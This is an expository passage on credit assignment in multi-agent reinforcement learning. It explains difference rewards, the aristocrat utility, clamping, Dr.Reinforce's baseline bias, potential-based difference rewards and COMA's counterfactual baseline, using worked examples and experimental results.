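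The bar problem suits difference rewards unusually well, because agents affect one another only through attendance and the designer knows the formula for the team reward. An agent's difference reward took even less computation than the team reward, since it requires only the attendance on the agent's own night. The comparison may also be flawed, because all three rules used the same learning settings. A difference reward is typically a few hundredths and the team reward as much as 13, so one setting for randomness might not suit both. In the 2001 experiments, Wolpert and Tumer picked the best amount of randomness for each rule separately, and the team reward still did worse.

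Difference rewards also did better than the team reward in a different kind of task, bin packing. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, gave each of 20 agents one item to pack, with the aim of filling as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, agents with a difference reward were using 3.3 bins on average, agents with the team reward were using 7.8, and simulated annealing, a standard search method, was using 6.0.

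### Why shares that add up to the total can mislead

Equal division did worst of the three rules, although it looks like the fairest. The agents' shares add up exactly to the team reward, so no credit is lost or counted twice.

Under equal division, each agent on a night with $y$ visitors receives $e^{-y/6}$, which is larger the emptier the night is. In the best arrangement, each of the 132 agents on the crowded night receives practically zero. If one of them moves to a good night, it becomes the seventh visitor and receives 0.31. The six agents already there each drop from 0.37 to 0.31, losing 0.34 between them, so the team is worse off by 0.03. Every agent on the crowded night has the same incentive to move, so agents keep moving to emptier nights until attendance evens out at 24 a night. The team reward is then about 3.1, close to the 3.25 in the experiment.

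With the difference reward, the same move earns the agent −0.03, and staying put earns it almost exactly 0. It stays.

The equal shares satisfy the requirement that any change making every agent better off must raise the total. Wolpert and colleagues considered this requirement and rejected it in favor of factoredness. Agents learn separately, and each one responds to how changes in its behavior affect its own reward. An agent can therefore learn a change that benefits it and harms six others, and the requirement doesn't cover that case.

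Difference rewards don't add up to the team reward, and they don't need to. At the best arrangement in the bar, the 36 agents on good nights earn about 0.034 each and the other 132 earn almost nothing, for a total of 1.2 when the team reward is 13.2. In the take/assist game, when A assists and B is ready, A earns 2 against the default of taking and B earns 4 against the default of being idle, for a total of 6, which is more than the team's 5. Each difference reward measures how much the result depended on that agent's choice, not the agent's share of the result. When both choices were necessary, both agents get credit for the same points.

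### Which action to use as the default

Any default leaves the ranking of the agent's actions intact, so the choice affects only how much noise the subtraction removes. Wolpert and Tumer tested three defaults in the bar: staying home, attending every night, and an average action in which the agent attends each night a little, in proportion to how the agents spread themselves when choosing at random. An agent could not take any of these actions, but it didn't need to, because the default is used only in the calculation. When agents picked one night a week, those with the average default quickly reached the best arrangement, those with the stay-home default did quite well, and those with the attend-every-night default did poorly. When agents had to pick six nights out of seven, attending every night was close to what they really did, and that default worked as well as the average.

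The pattern follows from the theory. Of all the terms a designer might subtract, the one that maximizes learnability is, under mild approximations, the team reward averaged over the agent's own possible actions. Wolpert and Tumer named the result the aristocrat utility, because it compares what the agent did with what the average action would have brought:

$$\mathrm{AU}_i(z) = G(z) - \sum_a \pi_i(a)\, G(a, z_{-i})$$

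Here $\pi_i(a)$ is the probability that the agent picks action $a$. In the take/assist game, suppose A assists half the time. The team reward averaged over A's actions is 4 when B is ready and 2 when B is idle. After subtracting this average, assisting earns A $+1$ when B is ready and $-1$ when B is idle, and taking earns it $-1$ and $+1$. If B is ready 80 percent of the time, assisting still leads by 1.2, but the typical spread for a given action falls from 1.13 to 0.8. Learnability therefore rises from 1.06 to 1.5, and A needs half as many attempts to reach the same certainty. Using "take" as the default gave no improvement over the team reward, and using "assist" would give none either. Subtracting the average works better because it splits B's influence between A's two actions, which makes the sum of the squared spreads smaller.

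The aristocrat utility has a self-consistency problem. Calculating it requires the probability of each of the agent's actions, but those probabilities change as the agent learns from the new reward, so the reward is no longer the aristocrat utility for the agent's actual behavior. Outdated probabilities make the reward noisier than it could be, but they don't misdirect the agent, because the subtracted term still doesn't depend on which action it took. Wolpert and Tumer usually avoided the problem by fixing a default in advance. The problem has largely gone away for neural network policies, because the network outputs the probabilities at every step. Castellini and colleagues recompute the average for each decision, which requires evaluating the reward once for every action available to the agent.

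How much the choice matters depends on the task. In one of Tumer and Wolpert's experiments, each agent decided whether to include one imprecise measuring device in a set, and the team tried to bring the set's average error close to zero. With 1,000 devices, agents trained on the aristocrat utility beat a greedy search by up to a factor of twenty. Agents trained on the team reward or on a difference reward with a fixed default benefited no more from extra devices than random selection did. But in Moghaddasi's wildfire simulator, replacing a firefighter's whole action with standing still gave the same reward as removing only its firefighting in all 256 cases tested.

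### Removing a message from a team of language models

When the agents are language models, the obvious default is an empty message, which means deleting what the agent wrote and letting the rest of the team finish without it. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera (2026) tried this with three agents that each describe one region of a chest X-ray and a fourth that combines the descriptions into a report. Each regional agent's reward was the score of the final report minus the score of a report written without its description. This system did slightly worse than one trained on the team reward on all seven measures of report quality, on both datasets. One standard measure of clinical accuracy was 0.52, compared with 0.56 for the team reward.

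Baba and colleagues suspect that the combining agent had never worked with a region missing, so the comparison reflected how well it handled an unfamiliar input as well as the value of the missing description. This cannot have changed which descriptions the reward favored on average. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Trace Is the State* that using an empty message as the default shifts the credit for every alternative message at a given point in the conversation by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. The shift differs between agents and between points, so it can do harm if the training algorithm pools credits from several points before comparing them.

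A poor default can also add noise, and this may be the better explanation. The variance of a difference reward is

$$\mathrm{Var}(G - G_c) = \mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(G_c) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(G, G_c)$$

where $G_c$ is the team reward with the default in place. The subtraction reduces noise only if the covariance is more than half the variance of $G_c$, meaning that the real and the imagined outcomes have to rise and fall together. Two reports written separately, one of them from an unfamiliar input, may not do so. Moghaddasi measured how much this matters in the wildfire simulator, where chance affects how a fire spreads. Computing the two outcomes with separate random draws instead of the same one made the variance of the difference reward 934 times larger. Nearly half of the sampled rewards came out negative, even though firefighting in the simulator can never make a fire worse.

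*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of default with a pair of models that solve math problems. A "Thinker" writes out some reasoning and a "Solver" gives the answer. The Thinker's reward was the pair's score minus the score the Solver got alone. Removing the Solver would leave no answer, so it was trained on a mixture of the pair's score and its score alone. On a set of 500 problems, pairs trained this way beat pairs trained on the team reward with all four base models tested, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points, or 5 to 11 problems. Results on other problem sets were mixed, and with a different training algorithm one model did 2.6 points worse on the 500 problems. The two methods also used different amounts of computation because of the extra Solver runs.

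Small gains are about what the theory predicts here. Both training algorithms score each answer against the average of a group of answers to the same problem. The Solver's performance alone on that problem doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote, so on average it is the same for every answer in the group, and comparing answers with the group average already removes it.

Chen and colleagues got a larger gain with a comparison closer to the aristocrat utility. Whenever an agent writes a message, their method samples several alternatives from that agent, so no agent has to cope with a missing message. It lets the team finish from each one and scores every message against the average of the others. Over five training runs, a two-agent team trained this way scored 8.3 points higher on the 500 problems than one trained with the stronger of two existing methods.

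### Making agents pay for what they cost others

Economists reached a similar idea through externalities. An externality is a cost or benefit to others that a person ignores when acting, like the loss of 0.34 that the seventh visitor imposes on the six already at the bar. One remedy is to charge people for the harm. If the seventh visitor receives its share of 0.31 and pays 0.34, it ends up with −0.03, which is its difference reward. More generally, if the team reward is a sum of individual rewards and an absent agent earns nothing, a difference reward with "absent" as the default equals the agent's individual reward plus its effect on everyone else's.

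The Groves mechanism in economics works on this principle, setting each participant's payoff to its marginal contribution to the total. People have their own preferences and may misreport them, so economists also need mechanisms, such as auctions, that give people a reason to be honest. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, observe that the designer of a group of learning agents doesn't have this problem, because the designer chooses the agents' goals directly.

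The designer can therefore use whichever default makes learning easiest, even if it doesn't represent the agent's absence. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari tested how much the default matters with 100 agents choosing formats for their home music systems. Each agent used three of four formats and preferred its neighbors to use the same ones. One version of the reward, modeled on the Groves mechanism, compared each agent's choice with using no format at all. Another compared it with using all four, which is much closer to what agents did, and outperformed the Groves version by a factor of more than 100.

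### What it costs to find out what would have happened

Computing a difference reward requires the team's result in a situation that never occurred. If the designer has a formula for the team reward, as in the bar, this takes one more calculation. Otherwise the designer has to simulate or estimate that result.

Tumer and Agogino (2007), in *Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management*, faced this problem with FACET, NASA's simulator of United States airspace. Each of their 20 agents controlled one point on the map and set how far apart aircraft had to fly when passing through it. Wider spacing eases congestion downstream but causes delays upstream, and the team reward penalized both. Because they used the simulator as a black box, they needed 21 runs for every learning step, one with the agents' actual actions and one for each agent with its action replaced by a default.

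They also tried a shortcut, since counting the aircraft in each sector is the slow part of the simulation and computing the penalties from those counts takes only microseconds. Each agent recorded the average count that followed each of its actions, used these averages to estimate how the count would have differed under its default, and applied the penalty formula to the corrected count.

| Training signal | Simulator runs | Learning steps | Team reward (closer to 0 is better) |
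|---|---|---|---|
| Exact difference reward | 44,100 | 2,100 | −219.9 |
| Estimated difference reward (better of two versions) | 2,100 | 2,100 | −232.5 |
| Exact difference reward | 2,100 | 100 | −277.0 |
| Team reward | 2,100 | 2,100 | −412.6 |
| Best of many random settings | 2,100 | 2,100 | −639.0 |

On the same budget of 2,100 runs, the exact difference reward allowed only a twentieth as many learning steps as the team reward but still beat it. The estimated difference reward beat both. Tumer and Agogino report up to 45 percent less congestion than with the team reward. In their follow-up, *Adaptive Management of Air Traffic Flow*, the agents could also delay departures and reroute aircraft, and the figure rose to 80 percent.

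The estimate weakens the guarantee. Its subtracted term contains a correction for the action the agent took, and if that correction is wrong, the term depends on the agent's action and can misdirect the agent's learning. Early in training, when the averages rested on few observations, the estimated reward worked no better than the team reward. Castellini and colleagues avoid this risk by training a network to predict the team reward from the situation and everyone's actions, then using its predictions only in the subtracted term and keeping the real reward in the first. The subtracted term then cannot depend on which action the agent took, so errors in the network add noise without changing the expected update. COMA instead takes both terms from a learned estimate of future return, so errors in that estimate can affect either one.

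The most direct way to compute a difference reward is to restore the simulator to an earlier moment and run it again. In Moghaddasi's simulator, four ground crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight a fire on a 64-by-64 grid. The program saves the complete state at every step, including the random number generator. It then replays the step once for each agent, without that agent's firefighting and with the same random draw for how the fire spreads. Moghaddasi trained eight teams with each reward, using the same learning algorithm. The burn score is how long each cell burned, up to a cap, averaged over the map, so lower is better.

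| Reward | Burn score | Burn score with both rule changes |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 26.6% | 21.2% |
| Local reward for treating cells on or next to the fire | 24.7% | 17.5% |
| Difference reward | 20.9% | 11.3% |

The rule changes made ground crews carry and refill their water and let them start a firebreak from burned ground. In both versions, the difference reward beat each of the other rewards in all eight pairs of runs with matching random seeds. The local reward fell short for the same kind of reason as equal division did in the bar. Two crews that treat the same cell both get the reward for it, and a crew is rewarded for working near the fire even when that saves nothing. The difference reward credits a crew only for the burning it prevented, so repeating a teammate's work earns zero.

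Few real environments allow such replays. Chen and colleagues point out that teams of language models often do, because everything a later agent reads is in the written record, so restoring the text up to some message restores the whole situation. This also saves computation, since only the messages after that point need regenerating. Chen and colleagues' training used 37 percent fewer tokens than a method with a learned critic. If an agent has meanwhile changed something that the text doesn't record, such as a database or a website, the replay starts from a different situation and the guarantee no longer holds.

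## Why can step-by-step difference rewards mislead an agent whose actions have later effects?

A difference reward is guaranteed to keep an agent working for the team only when the task is a single joint decision. In a task with many steps, a designer can compute a difference reward at every step and train the agent on the sum, but that sum can favor an action that is bad for the team.

Suppose agent A can either collect or prepare. Collecting earns the team 1 now and nothing at the next step. Preparing earns the team nothing now and 10 at the next step, whatever A does then. Preparing therefore earns the team more in total.

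If A chooses at even odds, the aristocrat utility at each step is the team reward minus the average team reward over A's possible actions. That average is 0.5 at step 1, and at step 2 it equals the actual reward because A's action at that step doesn't affect the reward.

| | Team reward, step 1 | Team reward, step 2 | Return | Difference, step 1 | Difference, step 2 | Sum of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
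| **A collects** | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| **A prepares** | 0 | 10 | 10 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Training on the sum of differences pushes A toward collecting, and the team ends up with 1 instead of 10. More episodes don't help, because the signal has no noise to average out. A's starting odds don't matter either, since collecting still scores 1 higher than preparing even if A starts out preparing 99 percent of the time.

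### Where the later reward goes

The difference at step 2 compares the actual reward with what the team would have received had A acted differently at step 2, after the same preparation. The team gets 10 in both cases, so the 10 cancels. A's preparation at step 1 earned the 10, but the difference at step 1 covers only the reward at step 1.

For an agent $i$ in general, the total that the designer subtracts from the return at step $t$ is

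$$B_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \gamma^l \sum_c \pi_i(c \mid s_{t+l})\, R(s_{t+l}, c, a_{-i,t+l})$$

where $s_{t+l}$ is the state $l$ steps later, $R$ is the team reward, $c$ runs over the agent's possible actions and $a_{-i,t+l}$ are the teammates' actions at that step. The term for $l = 0$ doesn't depend on the agent's current action. The later terms can, because the action may change the states that follow and what the teammates do in them.

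A baseline that contains anything the action affects usually biases the gradient (*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). The proof that a baseline adds no bias moves it outside the sum over actions, and *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) identifies this as the step that fails when the baseline varies with the action.

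The aristocrat utility subtracts the team reward averaged over the agent's own policy. Because the agent also draws its actions from that policy, the difference at any later step averages zero, however good or bad the state is. An action that leads to a valuable state therefore gets no credit for it on average. This biases the expected update, which contains only the immediate team reward, much as if the discount factor were 0.

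A fixed default action gives different results. Suppose the team receives the 10 only if A also harvests at step 2, and A currently harvests half the time and idles otherwise. Preparing is then worth 5 on average, which is still more than collecting. If the default at step 1 earns nothing, what A learns depends on which default is used at step 2.

| What the designer subtracts | A collects | A prepares | A learns to |
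|---|---|---|---|
| Average over A's actions | +0.5 | −0.5 | collect |
| Reward if A idles at step 2 | +1 | +5 | prepare |
| Reward if A harvests at step 2 | +1 | −5 | collect |

Over several steps, the choice of default action can therefore change the agent's goal as well as the noise in its reward. Idling works as the default here because it earns nothing, so A gets full credit for its own harvest. In the original example, where the 10 arrives whatever A does, an idling default also fails.

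### Fixing everything the action influences

Wolpert and Tumer's theory had covered this problem since 1999. Wolpert and colleagues defined an agent's effect set as everything, at any time, that would change if the agent's state changed at the starting moment. It includes the agent's own later actions, the later states of the environment and any teammates' actions that respond to them. To compute the reward, they replaced the whole effect set with a fixed value, an operation that they called clamping:

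$$g_i(\zeta) = G(\zeta) - G\big(\mathrm{CL}_{\text{eff}(i)}(\zeta)\big)$$

Here $\zeta$ is the complete record of the system over all time, $G$ is the team's total result, and $\mathrm{CL}_{\text{eff}(i)}$ sets everything in agent $i$'s effect set to the fixed value. By their Theorem 1, if every agent's reward has this form, the system is factored, meaning that no agent can gain by a change that hurts the team.

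Wolpert and Tumer's longer paper of the same year gives the proof. After clamping, the record contains only things the agent's choice cannot alter, so the subtracted term does not depend on that choice. Clamping more than the effect set is also safe, but clamping less can leave in something the agent influences. In the two-step example, the step-by-step difference replaces A's action at each step but keeps the state that A's preparation produced. If the designer instead clamps A's action and everything that follows from it to zero, the subtracted term is 0 in both cases, and A's rewards are 10 and 1.

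The clamped record need not be physically possible. Wolpert and Tumer considered this a strength, since the designer doesn't have to work out how the world would have developed without the agent. The designer needs to know only the actual record, the formula for the team's result and the extent of the effect set.

The effect set can be hard to find, and clamping a large one loses most of the benefit. Wolpert and colleagues showed that clamping makes a reward much more learnable when only a small part of the system is clamped. If an agent's first move changes what all its teammates do afterward, the designer must clamp nearly all of the rest of the episode. The resulting reward is close to the team return and has most of its noise.

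In the bar experiment, Wolpert and colleagues computed the difference reward week by week and clamped only the agent's own choice of night. They argued that this was a good approximation because agents influenced one another only by slightly changing one another's rewards, so an agent's action mainly affected its own later choices. They estimated that the difference reward was about 11 times as learnable as the team reward, and the agents reached the best arrangement.

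Step-by-step difference rewards are therefore safe when an agent's actions don't change other agents' later situations and the subtraction also removes whatever the agent has carried over from earlier steps. The second condition matters for a robot that has spent ten steps walking to a landmark. If the comparison removes the robot entirely at each step, the robot gets credit for every step it spends at the landmark. If the comparison replaces only the robot's latest move, it still has the robot standing next to the landmark, so the walk earns little or nothing.

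### Dr.Reinforce and its proof

Castellini and colleagues replace only the latest action. Their algorithm, Dr.Reinforce, modifies REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, by using the discounted sum of aristocrat utilities from each step onward instead of the team return. A second version, Dr.ReinforceR, uses their learned reward network when the designer doesn't know the reward formula.

They wanted to avoid learning a critic, which has to predict all future reward and learns partly from its own changing estimates. Predicting the reward for one step is ordinary regression against observed rewards.

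They tested the algorithms on a 10-by-10 grid with teams of 3, 5 and 8 agents. In the multi-rover task, the agents had to spread out over as many landmarks as there were agents. The team reward at each step depended on the distance from each landmark to its nearest agent, with a penalty for collisions. In the predator–prey task, the team received a bonus whenever the randomly moving prey was within one cell of an agent. They ran each method 10 times per setting, with learning rates tuned on teams of 3.

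In the multi-rover task, Dr.Reinforce learned good policies at every team size. Dr.ReinforceR did as well with 3 agents but fell behind with more, though it still beat COMA, which relies on a critic. In predator–prey, Dr.ReinforceR came close to Dr.Reinforce, while with 5 or 8 agents COMA did worse than agents trained separately on the team reward.

The 2022 journal version increased the number of runs to 30 and retuned the methods. Both versions of Dr.Reinforce still beat every other method in the multi-rover task, although their lead narrowed as teams grew. In predator–prey, however, agents trained separately on the team reward now did almost as well. Castellini and colleagues suggest that this task needs little coordination, since each predator can help just by reaching the prey and staying there.

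Neither task tests the two-step problem well. A rover that moves toward an uncovered landmark usually raises the team reward at once, so an agent trained only on immediate rewards can do well. In predator–prey, the reward for approaching prey does come later, but a network that has learned to step toward nearby prey may well do the same from farther away, because its input includes relative positions.

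Castellini and colleagues' theoretical claim is stronger than these results. In Lemma 1, they claim that when all agents observe the full state, training on the summed differences is equivalent to subtracting an unbiased baseline from the team return. Their theorem that the agents converge to a local optimum of the team's return depends on this lemma.

The two-step example is a counterexample. Agent A observes everything, and the reward and subtraction are the same as in Dr.Reinforce. With a one-parameter policy like the one in the take/assist game, when both actions are equally likely, the slope of the log-probability is $+0.5$ after preparing and $-0.5$ after collecting. The average update from each part of the signal is as follows.

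| Part of the signal | After collecting | After preparing | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team return | 1 | 10 | +2.25 |
| Subtracted total $B_t$ | 0.5 | 10.5 | +2.5 |
| Return minus $B_t$ | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

This baseline's average update is 2.5 rather than the zero expected of an unbiased baseline, which is enough to reverse the direction of learning.

The mistake is in how the proof handles later states. The expected update from the subtracted total is

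$$\sum_a \nabla \pi_i(a \mid s_t)\; \mathbb{E}\big[B_t \mid s_t, a\big]$$

and it vanishes for certain only if the expectation is the same for every action $a$. In the preprint, Castellini and colleagues treat $B_t$ as a constant and take it outside the sum. In the journal version, they write out the probabilities of the later states, which include the probability of the next state given the current action. They then move the gradient outside the sum over that action anyway.

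The journal version also covers partial observability, where each agent chooses actions based on its own history. Castellini and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline is biased in this setting, because later histories contain the agent's current action, and warn that performance could be arbitrarily bad. The same objection applies under full observability, since later states also depend on the current action.

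They propose three possible repairs without testing them. The first averages over a fixed set of action probabilities instead of the agent's current policy. The second uses the agent's policy from the current step for all later steps. Both still compute later rewards from the states that the agent's action produced. In the two-step example, if A prepares, the average at step 2 is 10 whatever probabilities the designer uses, so A still learns to collect. The third repair, potential-based reward shaping, does work.

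With a learned reward network, the later differences average to the network's prediction error in that state instead of zero. A network that still predicts zero everywhere subtracts nothing, so the agents learn from the ordinary team return. As the predictions improve, more of the later reward cancels, and the agents become more shortsighted. The earlier claim that errors in the network add only noise holds for a single decision but not for a sum over steps.

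Castellini and colleagues also tested Dr.ReinforceR on the StarCraft battles, with 10 runs on each map. It almost never did worse than the other methods in total reward, and it clearly beat COMA on several maps with mixed units. On one map, against many exploding units called banelings, COMA did well but Dr.ReinforceR did not. Castellini and colleagues suspect that their agents took the most rewarding action at each step, such as hitting an enemy in range, and so never experienced the reward for winning. On some other maps, their agents collected high rewards but won few battles. The bias would produce this behavior, but the experiments don't isolate it as the cause.

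Neither version corrects Lemma 1, and nobody seems to have published a separate correction. The closest thing to a reply is *Difference Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* by Li, Xie and Lu (2022), who warn that training directly on difference rewards may severely bias agents away from the original objective. They describe Castellini and colleagues' method as the extreme case in a family of methods whose bias generally grows as they subtract more future terms. They don't discuss the lemma.

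### Taking the difference of long-run value

One remedy is to compare the long-run values of the agent's actions instead of their immediate rewards. In the two-step example, preparing has a long-run value of 10 and collecting has a long-run value of 1, for an average of 5.5. Subtracting the average gives preparing a score of $+4.5$ and collecting a score of $-4.5$, which preserves the gap of 9. The average depends only on the current state and the teammates' current actions, so it is a valid baseline. COMA uses this method, with its critic supplying the long-run values.

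A designer who can replay the task doesn't need a critic. They can run each alternative action through to the end, as Chen and colleagues do with their language models' messages, so that the comparison includes all of each action's later effects.

### Paying the subtracted reward in advance

Another remedy comes from reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to make learning easier but can change the goal if done carelessly. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, recall an agent that was supposed to learn to ride a bicycle to a destination but learned to ride in circles, because it received a small reward for every step that it stayed balanced.

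Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The agent gains the potential of a state when it enters and gives it back when it leaves. Summed over an episode, everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, provided that the final state has a potential of zero. An agent riding in circles gains nothing.

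Devlin and colleagues turned the subtracted term of a difference reward into such a potential. In their method, Counterfactual as Potential (CaP), $\Phi(s)$ is what the team would earn in state $s$ without the agent. In the two-step example, the state after preparing has a potential of 10 and the other states have a potential of 0. With no discounting, preparing earns A $0 + 10 - 0 = 10$ at step 1 and $10 + 0 - 10 = 0$ at step 2. Collecting earns A 1 at step 1 and 0 at step 2. After A prepares, CaP subtracts 10 at step 2, as the difference reward does, but A has already received that 10 at step 1.

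CaP keeps the Nash equilibria of the game played with the team reward, though it may change which one the team reaches. But for an algorithm that learns from whole-episode returns, CaP only subtracts the potential of the current state and leaves in all the noise from later steps. It helps algorithms that learn from one step at a time more, because the reward for preparing arrives immediately.

Their other method, DRiP, adds a hand-designed potential to an ordinary difference reward. It keeps the equilibria of the game played with difference rewards, which may differ from those of the game played with the team reward. Devlin and colleagues inferred from an earlier proof about shaping that the two must differ in some task, but did not construct one. The two-step example is such a task, and no potential that meets the conditions would stop an agent trained with DRiP from learning to collect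 in it.

DRiP nevertheless did best in all the experiments, each with 30 runs. In one, 100 agents spread themselves over five sections of a beach, each of which was best with seven visitors. When the agents moved once per episode, DRiP converged 23.8 times faster than difference rewards alone. But its potential was unusually helpful because it steered each numbered agent toward a particular section. CaP beat the plain team reward. It also beat the team reward with a hand-designed potential added when agents moved five times per episode, but not when they moved once.

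In another experiment, four agents searched a grid for four points of interest. Agents trained on individual rewards did as well as those trained on difference rewards on a 10-by-10 grid and better on a 100-by-100 grid, where DRiP improved on difference rewards alone by 196 percent. The two-step problem doesn't explain the poor result for difference rewards here. Each agent chose its moves based only on its own position, so it could not influence where the others went, and the subtraction removed the agent's whole contribution, including its position.

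### Subtracting some of the future

Li, Xie and Lu looked for a compromise between CaP's guarantee and the noise reduction of full difference rewards. They began with a potential built from the aristocrat utility, so that the agent's reward at each step is

$$r_t + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a_i}[r_{t+1}] - \mathbb{E}_{a_i}[r_t]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{a_i}$ averages over the agent's own action and holds everyone else's fixed. They proved that this leaves each agent's policy gradient unchanged. In the two-step example, the totals are 9.5 for preparing and 0.5 for collecting, which are the team returns minus 0.5. But the method removes noise only from the current step.

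To remove more, they introduced a parameter $\beta$ between 0 and 1 that sets how much of each later average to subtract:

$$\sum_{l \ge 0} \gamma^l \big( r_{t+l} - \beta^{\,l+1}\, \mathbb{E}_{a_i}[r_{t+l}] \big)$$

At $\beta = 0$, this is the team return, and at $\beta = 1$, it is Dr.Reinforce's signal. Values in between subtract less from later rewards. In a 16-step game for two agents, larger values of $\beta$ worked better. Earlier actions didn't change later payoffs in that game, so subtracting the later averages removed noise without hiding any effect of the agent's choice.

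In the two-step example, preparing beats collecting only if $10(1-\beta^2)$ is more than 1, which requires $\beta$ below about 0.949. At $\beta = 0.9$, A learns to prepare, and at 0.95 it learns to collect. The range of $\beta$ in which A learns to prepare depends on the size of the later reward, which the designer usually doesn't know in advance. If preparing led to a reward of 2 instead of 10, it would still be better for the team, but A would learn to collect at any $\beta$ above about 0.71.

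## Does COMA's counterfactual baseline change the objective or only the noise?

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) introduced COMA for teams that receive one shared reward. COMA subtracts a single average from the long-run value of the team's joint action. Subtracting averages of later rewards instead can hide what an agent's action achieves later. If the long-run values are accurate, COMA's subtraction changes only the noise in each agent's updates, and every agent still learns from the whole team's return. However, COMA has to estimate those values, and errors in the estimates can push an agent in the wrong direction.

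### One critic for the whole team

All the agents share one policy network, and COMA trains a critic alongside it. The critic takes the full environment state $s$ and the agents' joint action $a$, and estimates $Q(s, a)$, the team's expected return if the agents take that action and then follow their current policies.

The critic learns by comparing each estimate with a target based on what happened next. The simplest target is the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the following step. Longer targets use several real rewards before adding an estimate, so they depend less on the critic's errors but contain more noise. COMA averages targets of all lengths, with weights that shrink by a factor of 0.8 for each extra step.

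Write $a_i$ for agent $i$'s action, $a_{-i}$ for its teammates' actions and $h_i$ for its history. COMA trains agent $i$ on the advantage

$$A_i(s, a) = Q(s, a_i, a_{-i}) - \sum_c \pi_i(c \mid h_i)\, Q(s, c, a_{-i})$$

The sum over the agent's possible actions $c$ is the counterfactual baseline. It is the value the team could expect if the agent chose again from its own policy while its teammates kept the same actions. The formula is the aristocrat utility with long-run value in place of immediate reward.

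The baseline requires a value for every action of the agent. A network with one output for each joint action would need 100,000 outputs for five agents with ten actions each. COMA's critic needs only ten, because it takes the teammates' actions as inputs and has one output for each action of a single agent. One evaluation of the network produces all of these values for that agent, and all the agents can be processed in one batch. The designer doesn't have to choose a default action or run extra simulations.

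### Why the baseline adds nothing to the expected update

The baseline depends on the state and on what the teammates did. It doesn't depend on which action the agent took, because it averages over all of them. Call it $b_i(s, a_{-i})$. Its expected contribution to agent $i$'s update is

$$-\sum_s d(s) \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i})\; b_i(s, a_{-i}) \sum_{a_i} \nabla \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) = 0$$

where $d(s)$ is how often the team visits state $s$ and $\pi_{-i}(a_{-i})$ is the probability of the teammates' actions. The agents act at the same moment, so the baseline is the same whichever action agent $i$ picks and can move outside the last sum. That sum is the gradient of 1, which is zero.

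COMA's baseline depends on the agent's own action probabilities, which change as the agent learns. This does no harm, because each update treats the baseline as a fixed number.

With the baseline gone, the expected update for all agents together is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\; Q(s, a)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla \log \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\; Q(s, a)\Big]$$

since a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. The product is the probability of the joint action, so this is the ordinary policy gradient of one imaginary agent that controls the whole team and maximizes its return. The reward weights are still equal, as they are when every agent learns directly from the team reward.

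Foerster and colleagues conclude that COMA converges to a local optimum of the team's return. The proof assumes a critic that learns much faster than the policy and whose mathematical form matches the policy's. Neural-network critics rarely meet the second condition, so the result is a useful guide but doesn't guarantee convergence in practice.

### COMA in the take/assist game

Suppose A assists half the time and B is ready half the time. The four outcomes are then equally likely, and the team reward averages 3. A's baseline is 4 when B is ready and 2 when B is idle, as with the aristocrat utility. B's baseline is 3 whatever A does.

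| Outcome | Team reward | Team reward minus team average | A's advantage | B's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A assists, B ready | 5 | +2 | +1 | +2 |
| A assists, B idle | 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| A takes, B ready | 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| A takes, B idle | 3 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

A's advantage for assisting is +1 if B is ready and −1 if B is idle, which averages to zero when B is ready half the time. B's advantage for being ready averages +1, so B learns to be ready more often. Once B is ready more than half the time, A's advantage for assisting is positive on average, and the team moves toward 5.

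The team average of 3 is also a valid baseline, but it leaves more noise in A's updates. The slope is $+0.5$ after an assist and $-0.5$ after a take, so A's four possible updates with the team average are $+1$, $-1$, 0 and 0, with a variance of 0.5. With COMA's baseline, they are $+0.5$, $-0.5$, $+0.5$ and $-0.5$, with a variance of 0.25. The average update is zero in both cases. B's updates are the same with either baseline, because its COMA baseline happens to equal the team average.

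COMA also does not remove the trap in which A always takes and B is always idle, because its expected update is the same as when training on the team reward.

### The StarCraft experiment

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, with one agent controlling each unit. They chose the game partly because nobody could return it to an earlier state and replay it, so difference rewards could not be computed by simulation. The team fought an equal enemy team run by the game's built-in program. Every agent received the same reward: the damage the team inflicted minus half the damage it took, plus 10 for each kill and at least 200 for a win.

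Agents could see only as far as their weapons could fire, which made the task much harder. In battles between teams of five marines, a hand-written rule that had all units advance and attack one enemy at a time won 98 percent when the units could see everything and 66 percent under the restricted view.

The COMA paper reports 35 runs of each method on each of four maps. Two of the comparison methods help separate the effect of the central critic from that of the baseline. In one, each agent had a critic that used only that agent's own history and action. The other kept COMA's central critic but replaced the counterfactual baseline with an estimate of the state's value, shared by all agents.

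| Map | Separate critics (better of two versions) | Central critic, no counterfactual baseline | COMA | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56% | 83% | 87% | 35% |
| 5 marines | 63% | 71% | 81% | 66% |
| 5 wraiths | 57% | 76% | 82% | 70% |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27% | 39% | 47% | 63% |

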